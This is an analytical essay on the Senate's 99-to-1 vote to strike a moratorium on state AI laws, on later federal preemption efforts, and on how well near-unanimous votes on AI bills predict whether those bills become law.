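On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise. Its text, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), cut the pause from ten years to five and kept the link to the $500 million. States could still enforce general laws on subjects such as child online safety, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's voice or likeness, but only if those laws dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

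Opponents attacked that phrase. *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* (Perrigo and Chow, 2025) describes a letter from 140 mostly left-leaning organisations arguing that companies could use the phrase to challenge nearly any state law in court. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said the deal "does nothing to protect kids or consumers" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*).

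Conservatives also opposed the clause. Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, said on his podcast that he had called Blackburn about removing it. The conservative lawyer Mike Davis and Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, campaigned against it too. Late on Monday Blackburn abandoned the deal, saying in a statement that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most".

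Cruz's claim that the compromise would have passed easily is hard to reconcile with the list of objectors. If Blackburn had supported the deal and Hawley, Paul, Johnson and all 47 Democrats had opposed it, the vote would have been 50 to 50, and Vance could have broken the tie in favour. If Moran had also opposed it, it would have lost 51 to 49. The deal could have passed easily only if several of these Republicans or some Democrats had accepted the new terms. Cruz may have known that they would, but no senator has said so publicly. On the public evidence, Blackburn's vote was close to pivotal.

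### The vote at four in the morning

Cruz took the floor at 4:04 a.m. on Tuesday. He called up the compromise, said that Trump had described it as "terrific" the night before, and complained that "the other side backed out". He then withdrew the compromise. He acknowledged that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter" and suggested that the Senate adopt by voice vote Blackburn's amendment to strike the clause.

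Blackburn asked for a roll call. The clerk started it at 4:09 a.m. and the result came at 4:24, according to the Senate Daily Press Gallery (2025), the office that serves newspaper reporters. The 99 to 1 tally exists because Blackburn, a leader of the winning side, wanted each senator's vote on record. The clause's main sponsor was willing to lose without a roll call.

The Senate adopted two other amendments that night by voice vote, the method Cruz had proposed, so no names were recorded. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted to end unemployment payments to people with million-dollar incomes, and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted earlier checks of Medicaid rolls for dead people. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, agreed to voice votes on both, although he opposed Ernst's amendment. Ernst told her colleagues that they had once backed a similar proposal 100 to 0, but that it never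 became law.

The AI vote was also far more lopsided than any other Senate roll call on the bill. The Congressional Record lists 43 roll calls, and in the other 42 the smaller side always had at least 21 votes. Apart from the leaders' own text, Blackburn's amendment was the only one to pass on a roll call, so the leaders had evidently stopped resisting it.

### Why Thom Tillis voted no

Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep the clause, and accounts differ on why. Perrigo and Chow quote a person with knowledge of the matter who thought the vote "may have been a mistake". Other observers said Tillis was opposing every amendment on principle. Brown and O'Brien note that he opposed the wider bill. MeriTalk mistakenly reported his vote as a yes.

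The roll calls narrow the possibilities a little. For ten other amendments that night, the Press Gallery's log identifies the senators who crossed party lines. Tillis voted no on all ten, but any Republican who disliked the bill might have had the same record. Seven came from Democrats, and nearly all Republicans opposed those. The eighth would have ended tax credits for wind and solar power, and 32 of the 53 Republicans voted no. The last two were the leaders' own versions of the bill, which Tillis, Collins and Paul all opposed.

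Tillis also did not vote no on every question. Shortly before 2 a.m. he joined all the other Republicans in voting to waive budget rules for a tax deduction for home educators. The record is consistent with either a habit of voting no on amendments or a mistake at the end of a long night. As an opponent of the bill, he also had little reason to help its managers by removing a clause that threatened it, although nothing shows that he thought of this. Two days earlier he had announced that he would not run for re-election, so an unpopular vote could do him little harm.

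None of these accounts describes the lone dissenting vote as support for the moratorium. Scaling methods rely heavily on dissenters, but this dissenter's vote is probably the least informative of the hundred.

### Four readings of the tally

Cantwell, who cosponsored the amendment, presented the result as a rejection of preemption. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, she said the Senate had come together to say that "we can't just run over good state consumer protection laws". Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the vote a clear message to the technology industry. But Cantwell also said the vote would allow Congress to work on a national AI framework, so even she was not ruling out federal law on the subject.

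Neil Chilson, who runs AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, had campaigned for the moratorium and gave a different account. He said that Republican leaders knew they had lost once Blackburn left the deal, and wanted to reunite the party before the vote on the whole bill. He said they planned to have all 100 senators vote to strike the moratorium, partly so that nobody would mistake the tally for a count of senators' actual positions. In his view, the opponents had won a very close fight.

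Chilson had an interest in making the defeat look small, and Cantwell and Markey had an interest in making it look large. He also thought Cruz had moved the vote, but according to the Congressional Record, Cruz proposed a voice vote and Blackburn demanded the roll call. The rest of his account fits other evidence. Perrigo and Chow report that Republicans dropped the idea once they saw it lacked the votes. Cruz's remark about colleagues who would rather not vote suggests that some Republicans were torn between the clause and their governors.

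However, the vote can't be explained only by leaders releasing senators from any promises. Those senators could still have voted to keep a clause they liked, and at most one did. Something else must have led them to join the winning side. The most likely reasons are that leaders asked for unity, as Chilson says, and that senators had nothing to gain by voting for an unpopular clause that was going to lose.

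A third possibility is a preference cascade that turned supporters of the clause against it. The sponsors had a deal on Sunday evening and almost no votes by Tuesday morning, and a cascade could explain that speed. But support would have collapsed just as fast if the leaders had released senators to vote as they wished. Only what the same senators did later can distinguish the two explanations.

Blackburn said on the floor that the Senate had shown it "cannot legislate on emerging technology" and listed bills on online privacy and digital copies of performers that it had failed to pass while states acted. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, she argued that states should be free to act until Congress passes "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety, performers' rights and data privacy. Her stated objection was to blocking state laws before federal rules exist, so it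 would disappear if Congress wrote those rules first.

Her reasons may not have been purely about policy, since she announced a campaign for governor of Tennessee the following month, and state powers matter more to a governor than to most senators. But her stated condition is specific enough to test, and others outside the Senate shared it. Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told StateScoop that preemption might have had a role alongside a substantive federal standard, but that removing state rules on the promise of later action was "completely unreasonable".

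The four readings lead to different forecasts.

| Explanation of the 99 votes | What should happen next if it is right |
|---|---|
| Almost all senators opposed overriding state AI laws | Leaders drop the idea, and new versions find few sponsors even with federal rules attached |
| Leaders lost narrowly and then released everyone | Leaders try again soon, with most Republicans still in favour |
| A cascade changed minds | Republicans who had backed the clause now oppose preemption and keep opposing it |
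| Senators objected to a text with no federal rules in it | Bare preemption keeps failing, while versions with federal rules attract sponsors from both parties |

Obsolete had reported that opponents of the moratorium feared Thune would bring it back in a wraparound amendment. Within hours of the vote, the leaders offered a late amendment without the moratorium, which passed 51 to 50 on Vance's vote. Collins, Paul and Tillis voted no, so one more Republican defection would have defeated it. Blackburn, Hawley and Johnson had all fought the moratorium, and restoring it would have risked the president's tax cuts if any of them refused to accept it. The leaders' loss was therefore real, even if the 99 votes exaggerated its size.

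The clause had no better prospects in the House, which passed the Senate's version on 3 July by 218 to 214. Greene had already said she would vote against the bill if the clause returned.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Republican leaders did not drop the idea. Soon after the vote Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said "We're still gonna work it". Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Trump called for a single federal standard in place of 50 state regimes and told Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". The NDAA is the defence policy bill, which attracts unrelated measures because Congress passes it every year.

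That attempt ended on 2 December. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision but that leaders were looking at other places "because there's still an interest", according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors had fiercely opposed including it.

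The episode is evidence against the simplest form of Cantwell's reading. The president, his AI adviser and the second-ranking House Republican supported preemption five months after a vote that was supposed to have ended the effort. The episode is also evidence against the cascade reading, because the leaders who had wanted preemption in June still wanted it in November.

The December failure is harder to interpret. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* read it as proof that Congress would not accept preemption without a meaningful federal standard, which agrees with Blackburn's explanation. But nobody had published the text, so outsiders could not be sure how much federal regulation it contained. The defence bill also needed 60 votes in the Senate, where the reconciliation bill had needed only a majority. Even if 50 senators had been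 privately willing to keep the moratorium in July, which is more than the public evidence suggests, preemption would still have been ten votes short in December. Chilson's account of the close fight could therefore be entirely right, and the attempt to put preemption in the defence bill would still have failed.

Transformer also predicted that supporters of preemption would have to concede far more when they tried a third time. It noted that Nathan Leamer, who runs an advocacy group funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already endorsed a framework that would have seemed too broad six months earlier.

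On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to withhold leftover broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. Broadband Breakfast put the total left over after states had paid for their networks at $21 billion.

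The order revived the approach that the Senate had struck by 99 to 1, with far more money attached. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order was partly a way to pressure states and partly a substitute for a vote that the White House could not win. It also asked the president's advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws, with exceptions that included child safety.

### Preemption with federal rules attached

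On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still regulate how people use and deploy the models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

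In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal standards, which state attorneys general could still enforce. A California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data would lapse.

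The draft differs from the 2025 clause on almost every point that critics had raised:

| | Senate clause, June 2025 | Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ten years, or five in the compromise | Three years |
| State laws affected | Most laws aimed at AI | Laws on developing models |
| Federal rules in return | None | Safety plans, with fines |
| How it binds states | Condition on new broadband money | Direct override |
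| Sponsors | Republicans | Three Republicans and three Democrats |

Attaching federal rules brought in Democratic sponsors, as Blackburn's explanation implied it would, but not the outside groups. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), had said after the 2025 vote that the moratorium failed partly because it offered no federal replacement, according to ARI. When a replacement was proposed in 2026, he called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

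Carson's objection rests on the difference between a federal floor, which sets minimum rules that states can exceed, and a ceiling, which stops them from going further. In a fast-moving field, a ceiling may leave nobody able to respond to a danger Congress did not foresee. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI took a softer line, saying that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" and that this one did not. Some of the 2025 opponents would evidently settle for better federal rules, while others object to any ceiling. The two groups sounded the same when they were opposing a proposal with no federal rules at all.

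The Senate's own negotiations are the clearest test of what the 99 votes showed about senators' preferences. In September 2026, Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a bill on the most advanced AI models that would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*. The bill would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge those decisions in federal court.

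All three negotiators had voted to strike the moratorium, and Klobuchar had also cosponsored the amendment. She now said that any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Stan describes a dispute over who would run the safety tests and how much power the government would have. Klobuchar's 2025 vote is compatible with wanting preemption on the right terms, and Cruz's and Thune's votes evidently did not mean that they had given up on it.

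The talks had not produced a law or a published text when Stan reported on them in mid-September. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. In September he said the committee might hold one after all.

By early December 2026, the published proposals had moved away from overriding state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major ones, none yet law, that would set minimum federal standards and leave stronger state laws in place. Trahan, who had accepted a three-year override in June, sponsors one of them, the revised FRONTIER Act. The second, from Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require federal approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The third, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, has one Republican backer and would put government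 evaluators inside AI companies.

### How the readings have fared

Later events contradict the claim that nearly all senators opposed preemption. Too many of the 99 have since worked on a bill that includes it, among them the majority leader, the committee chairman and a cosponsor of the amendment. There is also little support for the cascade reading, since nobody has identified a Republican who supported preemption before July 2025 and opposed it afterwards because of what happened that night. A cascade may explain how quickly support for the text collapsed, but it does not seem to have changed what senators wanted.

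The two remaining explanations fit different parts of the tally. The 47 Democrats and about seven Republicans had objected to the clause as written, or had good reason to, and at least some of them would accept preemption as part of a larger bargain. Most of the other 45 Republicans probably had no strong objection to it and joined because the outcome was already settled. Chilson's account fits them better, though leaders did not need to organise much. Few Republicans would have wanted to oppose their own governors over a clause that was already lost.

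This division is based on public statements, and a private count could move several senators from one group to the other. It also treats Democrats as a bloc, although Klobuchar is the only Democratic senator in these accounts who has entered negotiations on preemption. Others may have meant their votes to reject any override, as Markey's statement suggests.

Seventeen months after the vote, no federal law overrides state AI laws. The 99 to 1 tally correctly suggested that preemption would fail in that period, although a 54 to 46 split would probably have been enough to block it too. The tally was a misleading measure of how far apart the sides were by September 2026, when Cruz and Klobuchar were arguing about who should run the tests.

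## Other near-unanimous votes on AI bills and their outcomes

The Senate's 99 to 1 vote removed a clause from a bill, and the clause stayed out because nobody else had to agree. But a bill that passes one chamber, even unanimously, usually needs approval from another chamber and a president or governor to become law. Since 2024 legislators have passed several AI bills almost unanimously, and fewer than half have become law.

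### Choosing the cases

As with the budget amendments, a fixed rule decides which cases count. A bill has to meet two conditions:

- It deals mainly with AI or a closely related technology, such as advanced chips, data centres or online platforms.
- Since January 2024 a legislative chamber has passed it by unanimous consent or with at least 90 per cent of the yes and no votes.

The rule excludes some important laws that faced more opposition than any bill in the table below. In March 2024 the House voted 352 to 65, or 84 per cent, to ban TikTok unless its owner sold it, and a slightly revised version became law six weeks later as part of a foreign-aid package. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, passed the state senate by 29 to 8 on its final vote.

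| Bill | Near-unanimous vote | What a yes did | Who could still stop or change it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELVIS Act, Tennessee | House 93–0 and Senate 30–0, early 2024 | Approved protection against AI copies of a person's voice | A governor who had proposed it | Law in March 2024, ten weeks after the governor announced it |
| EU AI Act | European Parliament 523–46, March 2024 | Approved a text that governments had already accepted | National governments, then anyone amending the law later | In force within five months, but an amendment in 2026 postponed major duties |
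| SB 1047, California | State senate 32–1, May 2024 | Sent a first version to the Assembly | The Assembly, the senate in a second vote, the governor | Vetoed after four months |
| DEFIANCE Act | US Senate, unanimous consent, July 2024 and January 2026 | Sent the House a right to sue over sexual deepfakes | The House, the president | First version died after five months. Second not law by 30 September 2026, eight months on |
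| Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act | US Senate 91–3, July 2024 | Sent the House new duties for online platforms | The House, the president | Died after five months with no House vote |
| Take It Down Act | US Senate, unanimous consent, December 2024 and February 2025. House 409–2, April 2025 | Sent the bill to the House, then to the president | The House, then a president who had asked for the bill | First version died within a month. Second became law in three |
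| RAISE Act, New York | State senate 58–1, June 2025 | Approved safety duties for AI developers | The Assembly, the governor | Signed after six months, with an agreement to rewrite it |
| Remote Access Security Act | US House 369–22, January 2026 | Sent the Senate new export-control powers | The Senate, the president | Not law by 30 September 2026, eight months on |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | US House 417–3, September 2026 | Sent the Senate a bill on data centres' electricity costs | Any 41 senators | Blocked two weeks later |

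The table covers the best-known cases. The Senate also passes minor, little-noticed technology bills by unanimous consent, and state legislatures approve many narrow AI bills with hardly any opposition. The share of bills in the table that became law is therefore not a base rate. The table is more useful for seeing what stopped the others.

The size of the majority explains very little about the outcomes. The Ratepayer Protection Act had one of the largest majorities and lasted two weeks. Only three of the bills became law in roughly the form members voted for, and in each case whoever had to act next had already agreed.

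### When the next decision-maker has already agreed

The Take It Down Act, sponsored by Cruz and Klobuchar, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate first passed it by unanimous consent in December 2024, with a month left in that Congress. Congressional leaders included it in a large spending package, but the package collapsed before Christmas and the bill died.

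The sponsors reintroduced the bill in January 2025, and the Senate passed it again on 13 February. By then Melania Trump, the first lady, had taken up the cause, and in March the president told Congress that he looked forward to signing the bill. The House passed the Senate's text unchanged on 28 April, and the president signed it on 19 May.

Forecasters could have known before the House vote that the bill was almost certain to become law, because the Senate had passed the same text, House leaders had chosen to schedule it and the president had promised to sign it. Under the House's fast procedure for uncontroversial bills, it needed 274 of the 411 votes, so the other 135 yes votes did not affect the outcome.

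Tennessee's ELVIS Act was even more likely to become law, because Governor Bill Lee had announced the bill himself and no legislator in either chamber opposed it. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the national governments settled the text of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, three months before the Parliament voted on it.

The European Parliament's votes on the AI Act show how little a large majority reveals about what members want most. In June 2023 it voted 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a negotiating position that included a full ban on live facial recognition in public places. Governments insisted on exceptions for the police, and the Parliament later approved the weaker text by 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions. Many members must have voted for both. The second vote was a choice between the compromise and no law, so it cannot show whether they had changed their minds about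 facial recognition.

### When the other chamber has not agreed

The DEFIANCE Act overlaps heavily with the Take It Down Act, but lets victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible. The Senate passed it without objection in July 2024 and again in January 2026, during an outcry over sexual images that users had made with the chatbot Grok. Neither version had become law by 30 September 2026. That day Cruz described the Take It Down Act as the only major AI bill enacted in the current Congress, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

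The two bills had the same support in the Senate, as far as anyone can tell from the record. The White House campaigned for one of them, and House leaders put that one to a vote. Under unanimous consent, a senator who has doubts about a bill, or has never read it, can let it pass by not objecting.

The 91 to 3 vote for the Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act required more of senators, because they had to go on record. The bill's most disputed clause was a "duty of care", which would require platforms to take reasonable care that their design features do not harm minors. Critics said platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid being sued, and some House Republican leaders shared that worry. A House committee approved an altered version in September 2024, but it never reached the floor.

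Two years later the chambers were still divided over the duty of care. Ibrahim (2026) explains in *Rand Paul was right to block the Senate's attempt to censor*, an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine Reason, that the House passed online-safety legislation in June 2026 that borrowed parts of the Senate bill but left out that clause. In August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own version of the Kids Online Safety Act, but the two chambers still had to settle their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The 2024 tally was a good guide to the Senate, where support lasted, but not to the House, even though the reason for the House's resistance was public from the start.

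The Remote Access Security Act stalled in the Senate after passing the House. American export rules restrict the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company can rent time on the same chips in a data centre elsewhere. The bill would let the Commerce Department control that access too. The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but the Senate never took it up. The House then passed the new version by 369 to 22, and by Cruz's account it had not become law by the end of September either. One possible explanation is that being tough on China is a safe position for most House members, while companies that rent out chips can save their objections for the Senate. A crowded Senate calendar would produce the same result, and the House vote doesn't help distinguish between the two explanations.

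### 417 to 3 in the House and 57 to 43 in the Senate

The Ratepayer Protection Act is the clearest example of how much a bill's support can depend on where the vote takes place. Data centres use so much electricity that utilities have to expand the grid, and other customers may have to pay for it. The bill would direct states to consider a federal standard under which large users pay for those upgrades. States would have to start considering it within a year and finish within two, but they could reject it, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). A Republican and a Democrat led the bill in the House.

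The House passed the bill on 16 September 2026. Roll Call and the Associated Press both report a vote of 417 to 3, so nearly every House Democrat voted yes. The next day Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, objected. Heinrich said the bill did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill*.

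On 30 September a Senate motion to end debate on taking up the bill got 57 of the 60 votes it needed. Four Democrats (Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock) voted yes, so all 53 Republicans must have done so too. The other 43 members of the Democratic caucus voted no, although House Democrats had voted almost unanimously for the same text within the previous two weeks.

Senate Democrats said they objected to the bill's substance. Chuck Schumer, their leader, called it "toothless" and wanted a law making data centres pay. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) also describes it as "relatively toothless". Heinrich had a rival bill that would have federal regulators write binding rules. But House Democrats had voted for the same text, so its weakness cannot fully explain the change.

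The election is a better explanation. Husted was defending his seat against the former Democratic senator Sherrod Brown, whose campaign ads called Husted the "face of data centers". Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate* (2026), which carries the Associated Press's report, says Democrats knew the bill's success could help Husted. Punchbowl News, quoted in Goddard's *Senate Democrats Block Data Center Bill* (2026), described their choice as between looking bad for blocking a popular bill and handing Husted a win. Democrats denied that politics had anything to do with it.

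House Democrats did not face that choice because they were in the minority and could not have stopped the bill alone. A no vote would have lost them support at home without changing the outcome. About six in ten Americans wanted to limit the number of new data centres, and few members would want to explain a vote that looked friendly to the industry. Senate Democrats had the same voters to think about but had enough votes to block the bill, so the policy and Husted's prospects mattered more than they had in the House.

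Republicans were taking positions too. John Thune, the majority leader, used some of the Senate's last votes before the campaign on this bill and on a bill to ban members of Congress from buying shares. The second bill also contained voter-identification rules, which Democrats called a poison pill. Neither bill got 60 votes. Husted told reporters that passing his bill was a chance to prove to voters "whose side you're on".

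The two tallies show that a bill with 99 per cent support in one chamber can have less than 60 per cent in the other. A forecaster needed to know how many Democrats would help Republicans reach 60 in the decisive Senate vote, and nothing in the House roll call indicated that the number would be four.

### Governors who can refuse or rewrite

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and would have exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. The state senate passed it 32 to 1 in May 2024, with seven of the 40 senators not voting. A bill there needs 21 yes votes regardless of how many senators vote, so not voting has the same effect as voting no but leaves no opposition on record. Voting yes at that stage also didn't commit senators to the final text, because the Assembly was sure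 to change it and send it back.

Over the summer OpenAI, Google, Meta and several members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, weakened it in August. The Assembly passed the new version by 48 to 16, and nine senators voted no when it returned to the Senate. Opposition had grown even though the bill was milder, probably because senators were now sending it to the governor and the companies were paying attention.

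Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, arguing that it judged models by their size and cost instead of by the risks of how people use them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 of the Assembly's 80 members, and only 48 had voted for the bill. The legislature had not overridden a veto in more than forty years. Newsom's position was therefore a better guide to the bill's outcome than the 32 to 1 vote in May.

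New York's legislators were in a stronger position over the RAISE Act. It required developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Senate passed it 58 to 1 and the Assembly 119 to 22. An override needs 42 of 63 senators and 100 of 150 Assembly members, so on paper the bill had more than enough support to survive a veto.

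Governor Kathy Hochul still got most of what she wanted. New York governors often sign bills on condition that legislators amend them in the next session. The deal she reached in December 2025 cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, and based much of the text on California's SB 53. It kept the requirement that developers report safety incidents within 72 hours.

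The sponsors may have preferred a weaker law to a fight with a governor of their own party. They may also have doubted that everyone who voted yes would vote to override a veto, which would require defying her publicly. Either way, the 177 yes votes did not enable the legislature to insist on its own text. Although the vote was good evidence that New York would have some law on AI safety, it was poor evidence of what that law would contain.

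### When lawmakers return to a law

The EU AI Act became law without difficulty, but its most important duties were not due to apply until much later. Developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were to comply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. It postponed the duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

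Members who voted yes in 2024 approved a timetable, but nothing obliged them or their successors to keep it, and the June 2024 elections changed the Parliament's membership. A forecaster who treated the 523 votes as a promise that companies would face these rules in 2026 would have been wrong about the date, although the law remained in place.

Amendments can also make a law stricter. The Digital Omnibus added a ban on AI apps that create nude images of real people, effective 2 December 2026. Measures against sexual deepfakes have won large majorities on both sides of the Atlantic, and this one passed as part of a bill that governments and companies wanted for other reasons.

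### Bills that nobody voted against

Some measures have failed without any recorded vote against them. In October 2025 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their most advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate passed the whole bill by 77 to 20 but held no separate roll call on the provision, so no senator voted specifically against it.

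Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, opposed the provision, as did officials in the White House. House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final bill in December. Its opponents did not need to force a vote in October because they could wait for the negotiations, where nobody would record their positions. The lack of dissent in October showed only that nobody had yet wanted to spend effort on stopping the provision.

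By contrast, when a senator asks for unanimous consent on the floor, an opponent has to object in public. In the two weeks before the Senate left to campaign in 2026, individual senators blocked five technology bills by objecting.

| Date | Bill | Who objected | Stated reason | Earlier support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 September | AI Emergency Button Act | Rand Paul | Congress should study the technology first | None on record |
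| 17 September | Ratepayer Protection Act | Martin Heinrich | Too weak | House, 417–3 |
| 29 September | Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Ted Cruz | Too much power for a new board | None on record |
| 30 September | Kids Online Safety Act | Rand Paul | Threat to free speech | Committee, unanimous |
| 30 September | NO FAKES Act | Ted Cruz | Threat to free speech | Committee, unanimous |

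The first bill, from Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, would have required developers of advanced models to build in a way to switch them off. Paul asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee instead, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy refused, saying another study would cause more delay.

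Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sponsored the risk management bill, which would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with access to new models at least 45 days before release. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Warner said he had not spoken to a single member who didn't think Congress needed to act. Cruz agreed about the dangers but wanted a role for independent judges and said that federal standards must also deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, so near-unanimous support for action doesn't guarantee agreement on which bill to pass.

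The bill faced another obstacle besides Cruz's objection. On the same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson met technology executives at the White House and made no commitment to legislation. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill. Two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

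A lone objection is weak evidence of how many senators oppose a bill. When Heinrich objected to the data-centre bill, he appeared to be one senator against 417 members of the House, but the roll call 13 days later showed 43 senators on his side. Paul, however, may have had few allies on the Kids Online Safety Act, since only he, Mike Lee and Ron Wyden had voted against the 2024 version. That vote had already shown that Paul was willing to oppose the duty of care almost alone, so when a bill depends on unanimous consent, the names of the three dissenters were more useful than the 91 yes votes. The committee's unanimous vote in August did not include Paul, because he was not a member.

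Thune could have overcome Paul's objection by scheduling the bill and holding the votes needed to end debate, as the Senate had done in 2024, but that takes days of floor time, which was scarce at the end of September. Sponsors know this, and even a request that is likely to fail lets them give a speech and put a colleague's refusal on record just before an election. The requests were public, but it is harder to know what senators expected them to achieve.

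The NO FAKES Act would give every American a federal right over copies of their voice and likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June (McDermott 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). Cruz voted for it there, according to Raw Story, relaying Politico. On 30 September, Marsha Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill, and Cruz objected. He said it might cover satire and the AI videos that President Trump shares, and told Blackburn he was "happy to work with" her.

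Cruz's committee vote could not make the bill law, because the full Senate still had to consider it. If he had stayed silent on the floor, the Senate would have passed it that day. He may have taken the free-speech problem more seriously by the end of the summer, but he had another reason to hold the bill back. Raw Story reports that negotiators had failed to combine it with preemption and child safety in a larger package, and that Cruz had told Trump the package could not get through the Senate. A bill that Blackburn badly wants is more useful for negotiating a deal on preemption while it is still pending.

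## From a lopsided vote to a probability

Most bills die without a vote in either chamber, so a forecast about any bill should start from a low probability of enactment. *Predicting and understanding law-making with word vectors and an ensemble model* (Nay, 2017) covers 68,863 bills introduced in Congress between 2001 and 2015. About 4 per cent became law, and the rate was 4.3 per cent for House bills and 2.5 per cent for Senate bills.

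AI bills have done no better. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, searched 82,967 federal bills introduced since 2015 and found 558 with titles about AI, of which 14 became law, or 2.5 per cent. Some of the 558 were still pending, and a search by title misses AI provisions inside larger bills such as the annual defence bill. State legislatures pass far more of what they consider. On average they enact over 30 per cent of bills, according to Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle (2018), in *How Predictable is Your State?*

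### Predicting which bills become law

Predicting that no bill would pass would have been correct for 96 per cent of Nay's bills, so accuracy is a poor test. Nay used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the bill became law and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Using each chamber's past success rate as the forecast for all its bills scored 0.035.

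Nay's model learned from earlier Congresses and then predicted the next one. It combined the words of each bill with facts about its sponsor, committee and timing. It scored 0.029 using only what was available when a bill was introduced, and 0.021 using the latest text and number of cosponsors. The second score overstates how well the model forecasts, because 87 per cent of bills never got a new text, and those that did had usually made progress already.

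The Affordable Care Act began as a short bill about housing taxes for members of the armed forces, and the model gave that text a 23 per cent chance of becoming law. It gave the final 906-page text a 60 per cent chance.

Yano, Smith and Wilkerson (2012), in *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees*, modelled an earlier step, whether a bill gets out of committee. According to The Monkey Cage's *Congress's Magic Words* (2012), knowing the sponsor and other facts added surprisingly little once the model had a bill's words, and words about spending improved a bill's chances. For new bills, Nay found that facts about the sponsor and the political situation predicted enactment better than the text did. Having a sponsor from the majority party helped a great deal.

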